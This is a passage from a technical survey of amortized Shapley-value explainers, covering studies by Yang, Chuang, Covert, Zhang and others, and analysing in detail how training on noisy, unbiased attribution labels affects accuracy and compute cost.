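Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, wanted explanations that were stable as well as fast. On Yelp restaurant reviews, they ran KernelSHAP five times with different random seeds and compared how each pair of runs ranked the words. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, was only 0.16 with 200 samples and 0.63 with 8,000. Sampling 25 random orders took 184 seconds per review but gave a correlation of 0.84, so they used this method for the training labels. They found that about 5,000 labels gave good results on one task.

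They tested their BERT-based explainer on these reviews and on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For MNLI they took 9,815 existing explanations from a public dataset. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the 25-order labels.

| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 |
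| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 2 random orders | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 3 random orders | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 5 random orders | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Explainer plus 3 random orders | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Explainer plus 5 random orders | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Another 25 random orders | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The explainer takes less than 50 milliseconds per text, while KernelSHAP with 200 samples takes 3.5 seconds on Yelp. But the explainer is only as accurate as three random orders on Yelp and two on MNLI. An adapted version of FastSHAP did much worse (0.18 and 0.23), though limited memory restricted its training to 32 masked copies per text.

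The true upper bound is slightly higher than the last row, which Yang and colleagues treat as the bound. That row compares two noisy sets of 25 orders, but exact Shapley values have no noise and would correlate better with the labels. A standard correction, which is only approximate for rank correlations, estimates that correlation as the square root of the agreement between the two sets, or about 0.92 for Yelp and 0.87 for MNLI. Dividing the explainer's correlations with the labels by these numbers gives correlations with the exact values of about 0.67 for Yelp and 0.48 for MNLI. Label noise therefore accounts for only a small part of the explainer's shortfall.

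The paper also reports squared errors, but the explainer's error on Yelp, 0.0000045, is too low to be a valid comparison. Labels computed from two sets of 25 orders have a mean squared difference of 0.0066, so the noise in a single label is about 0.0033, and no explainer can have a measured error below that. Perhaps the calculation used a different scale or included padding tokens. Yang and colleagues recommend rank correlation as the main measure.

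Computing 5,000 labels at 184 seconds each takes 255 hours. The explainer is about as accurate as running three orders, which should take about 22 seconds per review. Compared with running three orders on every new review, the explainer would make up that time only after about 42,000 reviews. Compared with running 25 orders, which is more accurate than the explainer, it would do so after about 5,000.

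The explainer is more stable in that, once trained, it always gives the same scores for the same text, but retraining it can change them. When Yang and colleagues retrained it with different seeds, the rankings from different explainers had a correlation of 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI, about the same as for the labels. With a random tenth of the training data, the correlations fell to 0.40 and 0.45, which hardly supports the paper's claim that the explainer is stable at that size.

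Consistent results across retraining also don't show that the explainers are accurate. On MNLI, the retrained explainers agree with each other far more than with the labels (0.77 against 0.42). If their errors were independent, their expected agreement would be only about 0.23. They must be making largely the same mistakes, so averaging several of them would not help much.

A better use of extra computation is to start from the explainer's prediction and add a few random orders. On Yelp, the explainer plus three orders does as well as five orders alone. The benefit shrinks as the number of orders grows, and at five it is only 0.02 on either task. The published algorithm adds the prediction to the credits from $m$ orders but divides by $m$ instead of $m + 1$, which inflates the scores but leaves the ranking unchanged. In the toy model, a prediction of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and one order with credits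 (1, 0, 0.5) should average to (0.75, 0.25, 0.5), but the algorithm returns twice that.

Yang and colleagues also masked the highest-ranked words and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell. Masking the explainer's top words reduced accuracy more than masking those chosen by KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but less than masking those chosen by KernelSHAP with 2,000, even though the explainer had a higher rank correlation than the 2,000-sample version on Yelp. A high correlation over all the words in a review can evidently hide errors about the few that matter most.

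The explainer trained on Yelp transferred fairly well to a classifier's predictions on film reviews, with a correlation of about 0.50, compared with 0.46 for KernelSHAP with 100 samples. Yang and colleagues still advise checking the explainer before relying on it outside the domain it was trained on. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang's dissertation, repeats these experiments with the same numbers and adds no target models beyond BERT.

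### Training most of the network without labels

Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023) try to reduce the number of labels further in *CoRTX*. For each training example, their algorithm makes 30 to 300 copies with about half the features masked, runs the target model on all of them, and keeps the copy whose output is closest to the original's. It then uses contrastive learning to train an encoder, which learns to give the example and this copy similar representations and to give different examples dissimilar ones. The algorithm uses labels only afterward, to train a small network, the head, to turn the representations into attributions.

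The method assumes that if masking leaves the output almost unchanged, it also leaves the explanation almost unchanged. This assumption fails when features are redundant. In the toy model, (1, 1, 1) and its masked copy (1, 0, 1) both give 1.5, so the algorithm could well pair them, but their Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0.5). If it does pair them, the encoder learns similar representations for the two inputs, from which the head must predict different Shapley values.

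Chuang and colleagues prove a bound on the explainer's error for a new input $x$ with a masked copy $\tilde x$:

$$\|\phi(x) - \hat\phi(x)\| \le (1 + \sqrt{2}\,\gamma)\,|f(x) - f(\tilde x)| + \sqrt{d}\,\gamma + \mathcal{E} + K_\eta \|h_{\tilde x} - h_x\|.$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the training error, $h$ is the encoder's representations, and $K_\eta$ limits how fast the head's output can change. $\gamma$ is the length of $x$ times the maximum rate at which the target model's output can change. Choosing a close copy shrinks the first term, and training shrinks the last two. Nothing shrinks $\sqrt{d}\,\gamma$, because it depends only on the target model and the input.

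For the toy input (1, 1, 1), that term is at least 3. The Shapley values of any two inputs to the toy model are at most 1.5 apart, so the bound is uninformative. The proof also weights all feature subsets equally, which makes $\phi$ the Banzhaf value, but the experiments use Shapley values as labels.

The experimental results are better than the theory. One dataset contains census records with 13 features, few enough to compute exact Shapley values as labels. With labels for a quarter of the training data, about 6,500 people, Chuang and colleagues trained an explainer that matched KernelSHAP run with 1,024 queries per person. Their method also beat ordinary regression at every share of labels they tried, on both the census data and company records with 96 features. Replacing the closest masked copy with a random one made the results on the census data worse, so the selection rule helps.

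With labels for more than 5% of the data, the ordinary regression explainer outperformed FastSHAP, which trains without precomputed labels. For the census records, 5% is about 1,300 people. This is good evidence that a modest number of accurate labels can be enough to train a good explainer for tables with few features.

On CIFAR-10 images, CoRTX used labels for 5% of the training set. Its exclusion score was 0.373, compared with 0.420 for FastSHAP and 0.395 for KernelSHAP (lower is better). The inclusion scores (higher is better) were 0.774 for CoRTX, 0.782 for FastSHAP and 0.769 for KernelSHAP, which are too close to rank the three methods.

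However, training with few labels may still take many queries to the target model. Each CIFAR-10 label took 2,048 samples, while the contrastive stage runs the target model on 300 masked copies of each image. If it draws new copies every time it processes an image, as the published algorithm does, seven passes through the training set take more queries than labeling every image. Storing the copies and their outputs would avoid the repeated queries.

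### Labels that outlast one target model

These labels are all specific to one target model, so retraining that model makes them obsolete. In *LightningSHAP*, Napolitano and Cagliero (2026) point to intrusion detection and market forecasting, where models need frequent retraining and an explainer must be trained again each time. They train a single network, without labels, both to imitate the target model on subsets of features and to predict Shapley values. On medium and large tables, this cut the total time for training and use by 25% to 60% compared with earlier neural estimators.

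Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid attribution labels by building the explanation into the predictor. Their model, ShapPFN, adapts to a new table without retraining, and its prediction is a base value plus one score per feature. A term in its training loss penalizes scores that disagree with the model's outputs on masked inputs. The scores matched KernelSHAP's with an $R^2$ of 0.96, and computing them for 50 rows took 0.06 seconds, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. But ShapPFN explains only its own predictions, so it can't be used to explain an existing model.

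*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) reports some of the most detailed results among recent systems that learn from precomputed scores. The method is meant to explain any model of tabular data after computing the training labels once. Fonseca and Stoyanovich generate many synthetic tables from random causal graphs, train a small neural network on each, and compute that network's Shapley values, exactly if there are few features and by sampling otherwise. They then train a transformer to predict the Shapley values from the table's rows and the network's predictions. Given a real table and another model's predictions, the transformer can estimate Shapley values without querying that model.

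They compared it with ordinary explainers fitted to 2 to 10 Shapley explanations of the actual target model, a random forest. One of these explainers used TabPFN, a pretrained model for small tables. Each entry below is the average, over 11 datasets, of the reported correlation with the exact Shapley values.

| Explainer | 2 labels | 6 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
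| TabPFN | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Small neural network | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

ExplainerPFN averaged a correlation of 0.44 with no labels from the target model, about as good as the better explainers with six. Its results ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 across datasets. The highest correlation in the table for two labels on any single dataset was 0.41, which does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that explainers can reach high fidelity with as few as two labels.

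Ten Shapley explanations take little time to compute for a small table, so anyone who can query the model should usually start by computing them. ExplainerPFN is for people who cannot query the model, such as an outside auditor who has only a company's data and its model's decisions. The data and decisions do not fully determine the Shapley values. Suppose features 1 and 2 always have the same value in the data. A model that uses only feature 1 and a model that uses only feature 2 can make identical predictions on that data, yet their Shapley values differ. Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge this and aim for the average attribution over the kinds of models seen in training. An auditor cannot learn from that average which of the two features the company's model uses.

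## Why unbiased noisy labels can be enough

Averaging 20 or 25 random orders per label took most of the total time in these text experiments. Covert and colleagues train explainers on labels that take much less compute, though each would be a poor explanation by itself. Their method, stochastic amortization, relies on squared-error training, which pulls each prediction toward the average of the labels. Label errors can therefore cancel across examples, but only if they average to zero.

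### One random order as a label

A noisy oracle is a randomized procedure that returns a cheap estimate of the attribution target. The simplest one for Shapley values is permutation sampling, which averages each feature's credit over $k$ random orders:

$$\tilde a_i(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \Delta_i(S_{ij}),$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the set of features that come before feature $i$ in the $j$-th order. Every order is equally likely, so the expected label equals the exact Shapley value. Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased. It is unbiased for any $k$, including 1, and extra orders only reduce the scatter.

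For the toy input (1, 1, 1), a single order gives the label (1, 0, 0.5) if feature 1 comes before feature 2, and (0, 1, 0.5) otherwise. Each label is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), but the two are equally likely, so their average equals the Shapley values. The label variance is therefore 0.5 for one order and $0.5/k$ for $k$ orders. For the input (1, 0, 1), every order gives (1, 0, 0.5), so the label has no noise.

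### Separating noise from bias

Let $\bar a(x)$ be the average label that the oracle would give the input $x$. The expected squared distance between the explainer's prediction and a random label splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a(x;\theta) - \tilde a(x)\|^2 = \|a(x;\theta) - \bar a(x)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde a(x) - \bar a(x)\|^2.$$

Expanding the square also produces a cross term, but it averages to zero as long as the prediction does not depend on which label the oracle happened to draw. Averaging over all inputs gives

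$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{reg}}(\theta) = G(\theta) + N.$$

Here $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{reg}}$ is the loss on noisy labels, $G$ is the mean squared distance between the predictions and the average labels, and $N$ is the label variance. Since $N$ does not depend on $\theta$, it does not affect which parameters are best. For example, if the explainer predicts (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) for the toy input, its squared distance is 0.18 from one label and 0.98 from the other. The average is 0.58, which is the prediction's true squared error of 0.08 plus the label variance of 0.5.

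The aim, however, is to match the attribution target $a(x)$, which may differ from the average label. Let $B$ be the mean squared distance between the two, so that $B$ measures the label bias. The predictions, the average labels and the exact targets then behave like the corners of a triangle with sides $\sqrt{G}$, $\sqrt{B}$ and $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is the loss on exact labels. A side of a triangle can't be longer than the sum of the other two or shorter than their difference, and since $G = \tilde{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{reg}} - N$,

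$$\left(\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{reg}}(\theta) - N} - \sqrt{B}\right)^2 \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(\theta) \le \left(\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{reg}}(\theta) - N} + \sqrt{B}\right)^2.$$

With unbiased labels, $B$ is zero and the two bounds are equal. The noisy loss is then exactly $N$ higher than the exact loss for every explainer, so ranking explainers by either loss gives the same order. With biased labels, an explainer that learns the average labels perfectly has $G = 0$ but still has an error of exactly $B$. More examples and longer training can reduce $G$ but not $B$.

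### Equally wrong labels with different results

If a programmer forgets to shuffle the features and always adds them in column order, the label for (1, 1, 1) is always (1, 0, 0.5). Its squared error is 0.5, the same as for a label from one random order, but all of it is bias. Leave-one-out effects, used as a substitute for Shapley values that takes less computation, also have a squared error of 0.5.

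| Label for (1, 1, 1) | Squared error of one label | Squared bias | Variance | Lowest possible training loss | Explainer's true error at that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ten random orders | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Always column order | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The training loss is misleading here. The explainer trained on column-order labels reaches a loss of zero despite wrong predictions, while the one trained on random orders never gets below 0.5 even when its predictions are exactly right. Training on the column-order labels would make an initially correct explainer worse.

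An estimator's accuracy on single examples is therefore a poor guide to its value as a source of labels. Covert and colleagues found that SGD-Shapley, for example, has a low squared error but a substantial bias. A programming mistake can cause a similar problem. If a program draws one random order and reuses it for the whole training set, each label is unbiased on its own, but the errors are shared across examples, so training can't cancel them.

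### The same idea in image denoising

Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) had already used this property of squared error to train networks that remove noise from photographs. Such a network normally learns from pairs of a noisy picture and a clean one. *Noise2Noise* replaced the clean picture with a second noisy picture of the same scene. The network can't predict the noise in the second picture from the first, so it minimizes squared error by predicting the average of all the noisy versions, which is the clean picture. On standard test images with artificial noise, this method scored 31.61 decibels, compared with 31.63 for training on clean pictures (higher is better). The training loss did not fall during training, as expected if nearly all of it is the constant $N$.

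Lehtinen et al.'s experiment with computer-generated scenes is closer to attribution because its noise also comes from random sampling. A renderer averages over random light paths, much as permutation sampling averages over random orders. Target images with 64 paths per pixel were about 2,000 times faster to produce than clean ones with 131,000. But training on the noisy targets took 4,000 passes through the data to reach the quality that clean targets gave after 2,000, and Lehtinen and colleagues suspect that some gap would always remain with the same limited set of images.

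### SimSHAP: a new label at every step

Zhang and colleagues arrived at noisy labels independently in a method called SimSHAP. Covert and colleagues compute one label per example before training and reuse it, whereas SimSHAP makes a new one whenever it needs one. At each training step it picks an input $x$, draws $M$ random subsets of its features, and runs the target model on each subset. From the outputs it computes the label

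$$\tilde a_i(x) = \frac{f(x) - f(x_\emptyset)}{d} + \frac{\gamma}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} c_i(S_k)\, f(x_{S_k}),$$

where $c_i(S)$ is $d - |S|$ if the subset contains feature $i$ and $-|S|$ if it doesn't. It then adjusts the explainer to reduce the squared distance to this label, and discards the label.

The formula first divides the total change in output equally among the features. Each subset then raises the scores of its members and lowers the scores of the other features, in proportion to the model's output on it. The probability of drawing a subset $S$ is $1 / \big[\gamma \binom{d}{|S|} |S| (d-|S|)\big]$, where $\gamma$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This probability is proportional to the subset's weight in KernelSHAP's fit. Sampling subsets with these probabilities makes the expected label equal to the exact Shapley value.

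Individual labels can be far from their average. In the toy model, $\gamma$ is 1 and the six possible subsets are equally likely. Drawing only feature 1 gives the label (2.5, −0.5, −0.5), and drawing features 2 and 3 gives (−2.5, 2, 2). The six labels average to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), but their variance is 7.75, far above the 0.5 of a single random order. Zhang and colleagues draw subsets in complementary pairs in their experiments, which greatly reduces the variance. The two labels above average to (0, 0.75, 0.75), and over all such pairs the variance of the averaged labels is 0.375. This is lower than the variance of one random order, which also takes two queries besides those on the full and empty inputs.

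Zhang and colleagues give their own proof that noise adds only a constant to the loss. They assume that the noise is independent of the input, which is false even for the toy model, where random-order labels are noisy for (1, 1, 1) and exact for (1, 0, 1). Their conclusion still holds because the decomposition only requires the noise to average to zero for each input, even if its size varies between inputs.

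When the labels are new at every step, regression-based and objective-based amortization are almost the same. As Covert and colleagues note, the expected squared distance to an unbiased random label is an objective whose minimizer is the attribution target. Unbiased noisy values also work inside other squared losses. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, explain agents that learn by trial and error. They remove features with the conditional average, which they normally train a separate network to predict. In one variant, they replace that network's prediction in FastSHAP's loss with a sample from a single random situation that shares the remaining features. They prove that the minimizer is still the exact Shapley values. The training steps are noisier, but in a small code-breaking game the variant did as well as training with exact averages.

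### How much noise slows training

The decomposition identifies the best explainer but gives no indication of how long training takes to find it. Covert and colleagues prove a result for the simplest case, a linear explainer $a(x;\theta) = \theta x$, where $\theta$ is a matrix. They assume that the average label is also linear in $x$, with a matrix of size at most $R$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts $\theta$ after each randomly drawn example and its label. The steps shrink over time, and the procedure scales $\theta$ back whenever its size exceeds $R$. After $T$ steps, it returns a weighted average $\bar\theta_T$ of all the matrices along the way, with more weight on later ones. Then

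$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{reg}}(\bar\theta_T)\big] - N \le \frac{4\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_p)\,\big(N_q + 4\,\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_q)\,R^2\big)}{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_p)\,(T+1)}.$$

The left side is the expected value of $G$, the squared distance from the average labels. If the labels are unbiased, this is also the explainer's expected error against the exact targets.

The right side has $T + 1$ in the denominator, so doubling the number of steps roughly halves the bound. $N_q$ is the average label variance, with more weight on inputs whose vectors $x$ are long, because a linear explainer's update is proportional to $x$ and a long $x$ therefore amplifies the noise in its label. The term with $R^2$ is present even when the labels are exact. It reflects how far the explainer may have to move and how much the updates vary between inputs.

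The remaining quantities describe the inputs. $\Sigma_p$ is the average of $xx^\top$, and its trace is the average squared length of an input. $\Sigma_q$ is the same average with the extra weight on long inputs, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue. $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_p$. It is small when some combination of features is nearly always close to zero, and the data then contain little information about how the scores depend on that combination. If two features are always equal, $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

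In practice the bound is very loose. The toy model's Shapley values are not linear in its three features, but they become linear if the explainer also receives the product $x_1 x_2$ as a fourth feature, since $\phi_1 = x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} x_1 x_2$ and $\phi_2 = x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2} x_1 x_2$. If all eight inputs are equally common and each label comes from one random order, the right side of the bound is about $2{,}700/(T+1)$. It takes about 3,600 steps to fall below 0.75, the error of an explainer that always predicts zero.

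Label noise contributes only about 1% of the toy model's bound, but this understates its effect. With exact labels and a linear target, stochastic gradient descent with a suitable fixed step size converges exponentially, much faster than $1/T$. The theorem is therefore good evidence that noise need not prevent learning, but we can't use it to estimate how many extra steps the noise will require.

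The decomposition and the two-sided bound hold for any explainer, but the convergence rate does not carry over to neural networks because their loss is not convex in the parameters, so training can settle on a poor solution. The weighting by input length is also specific to linear explainers. Covert and colleagues expect variance to slow the training of neural networks too, but they do not prove it. The theorem also assumes every step draws a new example and a new label. In their experiments, training makes many passes over the same stored labels, so even for a linear explainer the theorem would cover only the first pass.

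### What the argument assumes

The conclusion that a network trained on noisy labels will predict accurate attributions depends on five assumptions, each of which can be disputed: the labels are unbiased, the loss is squared error, the network can represent the attributions, there are enough examples, and the network doesn't memorize individual labels.

Several popular estimators are biased, including KernelSHAP. Its weighted fit inverts a matrix built from the random subsets, and averaging these inverses does not give the inverse of the average matrix. But a small bias does little harm. If the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.49, the labels have a mean squared error of 0.5, while an explainer that learns their average has an error of 0.01. KernelSHAP's bias also shrinks as the number of subsets grows, and an unbiased version computes the matrix exactly, which is possible because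 the matrix does not depend on the target model. Shortcuts such as stopping partway through each random order are riskier because they can introduce a bias that training cannot remove.

A better estimator reduces the noise without requiring more queries. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) combines random sampling with a fitted model, such as a set of decision trees, whose Shapley values are quick to compute. The resulting estimator's error can be 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling. The cross-fitted version is the right one for training labels because it is unbiased. It fits the model on one part of the samples and corrects it with another.

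Squared error is essential because the mean minimizes it. The median minimizes absolute error, so with that loss any prediction between 0 and 1 would be equally good for feature 1 in the toy example. Even with squared error, transforming the labels before training can undo the benefit. Lehtinen and colleagues found that compressing the brightness of their noisy target images made the results visibly too dark, because the average of the compressed values differs from the compressed value of the average. Transforming only the inputs avoids this problem.

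A network may be unable to represent the attributions, like GRAIL's first explainer, which had no information about position. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim convergence to the true Shapley values only for a network with enough capacity. This limitation applies to exact labels too. If the noisy labels are unbiased, the noisy loss equals the exact loss plus a constant that does not depend on the network's parameters, so the best explainer that a limited network can represent is the same with either kind of label.

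The number of examples is a more serious concern, because the decomposition describes an average over unlimited data. If the toy input (1, 1, 1) occurs $n$ times in the training set, each time with a new one-order label, an explainer that predicts the average label has an expected squared error of $0.5/n$. With photographs, hardly any input occurs twice, so the network has to average over similar images, which works only if they have similar attributions. For example, averaging the exact scores for (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) would give (0.75, 0.25, 0.5), which is wrong for both.

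For a fixed number of queries, there is still a good argument for using many noisy labels rather than a few accurate ones. A thousand examples with one order each use as many random orders as a hundred examples with ten each, and they cover more of the possible inputs. Lehtinen and colleagues tested this trade-off with 2,000 noisy exposures in total. Two exposures of each of 1,000 pictures gave better results than 20 exposures of each of 100 pictures, with 19 of the 20 combined into a clean target.

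This evidence carries over to attributions only in part. A single training crop in Lehtinen and colleagues' experiments had 65,536 pixels with independent noise, whereas an attribution label for an image may have only 196 scores, and their errors are correlated. In the toy model, whenever feature 1 gets too much credit, feature 2 gets too little. When Lehtinen and colleagues gave neighboring pixels correlated noise, training was slower, but the final quality was nearly the same.

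The argument fails if the network memorizes the labels. The cross term vanishes only if the prediction is independent of the noise in the label, and this may no longer hold after many passes over the same stored labels. If (1, 1, 1) occurs once in the training set, with the label (1, 0, 0.5), a flexible network can learn that label exactly. Its training loss on that example is then zero, but its true error is 0.5, as with the column-order labels. A network with enough capacity to represent complicated attributions can usually memorize labels too. A training loss well below the label variance is a warning sign, because an explainer could not achieve it on new labels.

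SimSHAP avoids the problem by never showing the network the same noise twice. In the experiments on tabular data, this took 64,000 queries per row, from 64 subsets on each of 1,000 passes through the data. The network can still generalize poorly from too few inputs. On the small Iris dataset of flower measurements, its error was much larger with 5 training flowers than with 120. Zhang and colleagues suggest that with few examples the network learns the noise, but they did not train on exact labels for comparison, and five flowers would probably be too few even without noise.

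Covert and colleagues keep their stored labels and instead select the version of the explainer that performs best on separate validation images, which also have only noisy labels. The explainer was not trained on those labels, so its expected validation loss is its true error plus a constant, and both are lowest at the same point in training. The method can therefore detect memorization without exact attributions. But the constant is unknown, so a validation loss of 0.6 could mean an accurate explainer with very noisy labels or a poor explainer with cleaner ones. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that very noisy labels can make training ineffective, and that it is hard to know in advance how much computation the labels require for a desired accuracy.

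## Tests of noisy labels: accuracy, cost and training-set size

Theory does not establish how much label noise a neural network can tolerate in practice. Covert and colleagues measured this on photographs from Imagenette. Their target model was ViT-Base, a transformer that classifies images, and they divided each photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. The explainer started as a copy of the classifier, with an extra attention layer and three more layers that output one score per patch and class. They trained it on 9,469 images with one noisy label each and validated it on another 1,962 with equally noisy labels.

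### Good predictions from poor labels

Most of the labels came from KernelSHAP, which draws subsets of patches in proportion to their Shapley weights. Every subset gives one approximate equation,

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i \approx f(x_S) - f(x_\emptyset),$$

and KernelSHAP finds the scores that fit these equations best while adding up to exactly $f(x) - f(x_\emptyset)$.

KernelSHAP's scores can be far off when it samples few subsets. In the toy model, the scores must add up to 1.5, the output with all features present. If KernelSHAP draws only {1} and {2}, each of which gives an output of 1, the fit is (1, 1, −0.5). Feature 3 gets a negative score although it always raises the output. With 196 patches, there are 195 unknowns once the sum is fixed, so a label computed from 512 samples has only 2.6 equations per unknown.

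An explainer trained on these 512-sample labels was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000 samples per image. KernelSHAP's squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples, so the explainer's squared error was about one fortieth of that in its labels. The reference scores used a million samples for each of 100 images, so by the same rule their noise is about 2% of the explainer's error, too little to affect the comparison.

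Labels computed from more samples made the explainer even more accurate, and across all settings its accuracy matched that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples. Labels from permutation sampling worked similarly well. Banzhaf values and LIME scores were harder to learn because their size varies more from image to image.

These results are for images in the training set, where the explainer might have benefited from seeing a label. It was also more accurate than its labels on unseen images. When Covert and colleagues varied the size of the training set, the explainer kept a clear advantage on unseen images over KernelSHAP with 2,440 queries per image for most sizes. That comparison favors KernelSHAP, because the explainer needed only one forward pass per image, the equivalent of 1.2 queries.

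### Why SGD-Shapley labels failed

SGD-Shapley solves the same fitting problem as KernelSHAP, but only approximately. It starts from a guess and takes a few subsets at a time. At each step, it moves the scores slightly closer to matching the model's outputs, then adjusts them to add up to the required total. When Covert and colleagues tuned it carefully and averaged the scores over all the steps, its labels often had a lower squared error than those from KernelSHAP or permutation sampling with the same number of samples.

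Yet the explainer trained on SGD-Shapley labels did worse than the labels themselves on squared error, two kinds of correlation with the reference scores, and the share of scores with the right sign. Covert and colleagues attribute this to the estimator's bias, which earlier research had documented.

The bias probably comes from the starting guess. Suppose SGD-Shapley starts by splitting the output equally and stops halfway to the solution. For the toy input (1, 0, 1), it starts at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the Shapley values are (1, 0, 0.5), and the label is about (0.75, 0.25, 0.5). The squared error is only 0.125, but the label is nearly the same on every run, so training can't average the error out.

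Bias alone doesn't explain why the predictions were less accurate than the labels. An explainer that learned the average label perfectly would keep the bias but lose the noise, so it would be at least as accurate as the labels. A real explainer can do worse only if its fitting error outweighs the noise it removes. This could plausibly happen with SGD-Shapley, because small steps and averaging probably leave little noise to remove. KernelSHAP labels have far more noise and, judging by the results, not much bias.

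### What training costs

The cost of an explainer includes its training as well as its labels. One query to the classifier takes 17.6 billion arithmetic operations, and a forward pass through the slightly larger explainer takes 21.3 billion. The backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass, and updating the parameters adds very little. One epoch, a single pass through the training set, therefore costs as much per image as

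$$\frac{3 \times 21.34 + 0.03}{17.56} \approx 3.65$$

queries. Fifty epochs cost about 182 queries per image, and most runs needed fewer than 25.

Covert and colleagues compared KernelSHAP with a trained explainer at equal compute. KernelSHAP used its default of 2,440 samples per image. The explainer's labels used 2,257, and the compute saved on the other 183 went to 50 epochs of training. The explainer had lower error at every training-set size from 250 to about 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with the number of images.

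This accounting excludes the validation labels. They add about 21% to the number of labeling queries for the full training set, which is unlikely to change the result, but they matter more for small training sets. If the smallest runs also used all 1,962 validation images, labeling those images took nearly eight times as many queries as labeling the 250 training images. In that case, the advantage at that size may disappear for someone who has only 250 images and no validation labels.

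The fortyfold speedup that Covert and colleagues report is also based on labels only (20,000 samples against 512). With 25 epochs of training and the validation labels included, the explainer took about 710 queries per training image, so the speedup was closer to 28-fold. Each additional training run, for example to try another learning rate, adds about 90 queries per image.

### Comparisons with FastSHAP

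FastSHAP is a stronger baseline than KernelSHAP because it also trains an explainer. Covert and colleagues compared it with their own explainer, which they trained on labels from permutation sampling, using the same ViT-Base architecture for both. FastSHAP needs no such labels, but it ran the classifier on 32 subsets per image at each training step. For the same total compute, the two explainers had similar errors, though FastSHAP was slightly more accurate at the largest amount of compute. Both were much more accurate than KernelSHAP run on each image.

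Noisy labels have no clear accuracy advantage over FastSHAP. Their main advantages are that training is ordinary regression and that any unbiased estimator can supply the labels. The choice of estimator could matter, because permutation sampling's average error was 1.7 times KernelSHAP's in a benchmark by Witter and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues got similar results with SimSHAP, which draws a new noisy label at every training step. On three tabular datasets it was about as accurate as FastSHAP and trained faster, but on CIFAR-10 images it took over three times as long.

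| Dataset | Features | SimSHAP training, minutes | FastSHAP training, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 12 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| News articles | 60 | 7.6 | 16.2 |
| Company bankruptcies | 96 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 324 | 98 |

Exact Shapley values were not available for CIFAR-10, so the methods were tested by adding or removing image regions in order of importance and recording the classifier's response. SimSHAP scored 0.757 for insertion and FastSHAP 0.748 (higher is better), a difference far smaller than the variation between images. SimSHAP did better on deletion, at −0.302 against −0.133 (lower is better). KernelSHAP had the best deletion score, −0.443, but a much worse insertion score, 0.430.

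The census result is weak evidence for the value of noisy labels. A record with 12 features has only 4,096 subsets, so computing its exact Shapley values once would have taken about a sixteenth of the 64,000 queries SimSHAP used per record. Noisy labels are useful when exact ones would take too many queries to compute, as they would with 60 or 96 features.

### Many noisy labels or a few accurate ones?

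Someone who can afford 10,000 random orders could use one order on each of 10,000 examples, or 50 orders on each of 200. Linear regression gives an exact answer in a simple case. Suppose the explainer is linear, its $d$ inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, and the true scores are also linear in the inputs. Let $s^2/k$ be the noise variance of a label that averages $k$ orders. After an ordinary least-squares fit to $n$ examples, the expected squared error that label noise causes on a new input is

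$$\frac{s^2}{k} \cdot \frac{d}{n - d - 1}$$

for each score. The error grows with $d$ because the fit has to estimate $d$ coefficients from the same noisy labels. It becomes very large as $n$ approaches $d + 1$, where there are barely enough examples to determine them.

If the total number of orders $B = nk$ is fixed, we can substitute $n = B/k$ and get

$$\frac{s^2 d}{B - k(d+1)}.$$

A larger $k$ always makes this worse. When $d = 100$, adding one more order to every label has the same effect as removing 101 orders from the budget. With a budget of 10,000 orders, that hardly matters when $k$ is small, but it matters a great deal once $k$ gets near 100.

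The budget in this calculation covers only labeling. In the Imagenette experiments, 50 epochs of training took the equivalent of about 182 queries per image, and one random order over 196 patches takes 197. Training on an example therefore takes about as much compute as adding one order to its label. If the budget also covers training, the number of examples falls to $B/(k+1)$. The table gives both versions for $s^2 = 1$ and $B = 10{,}000$.

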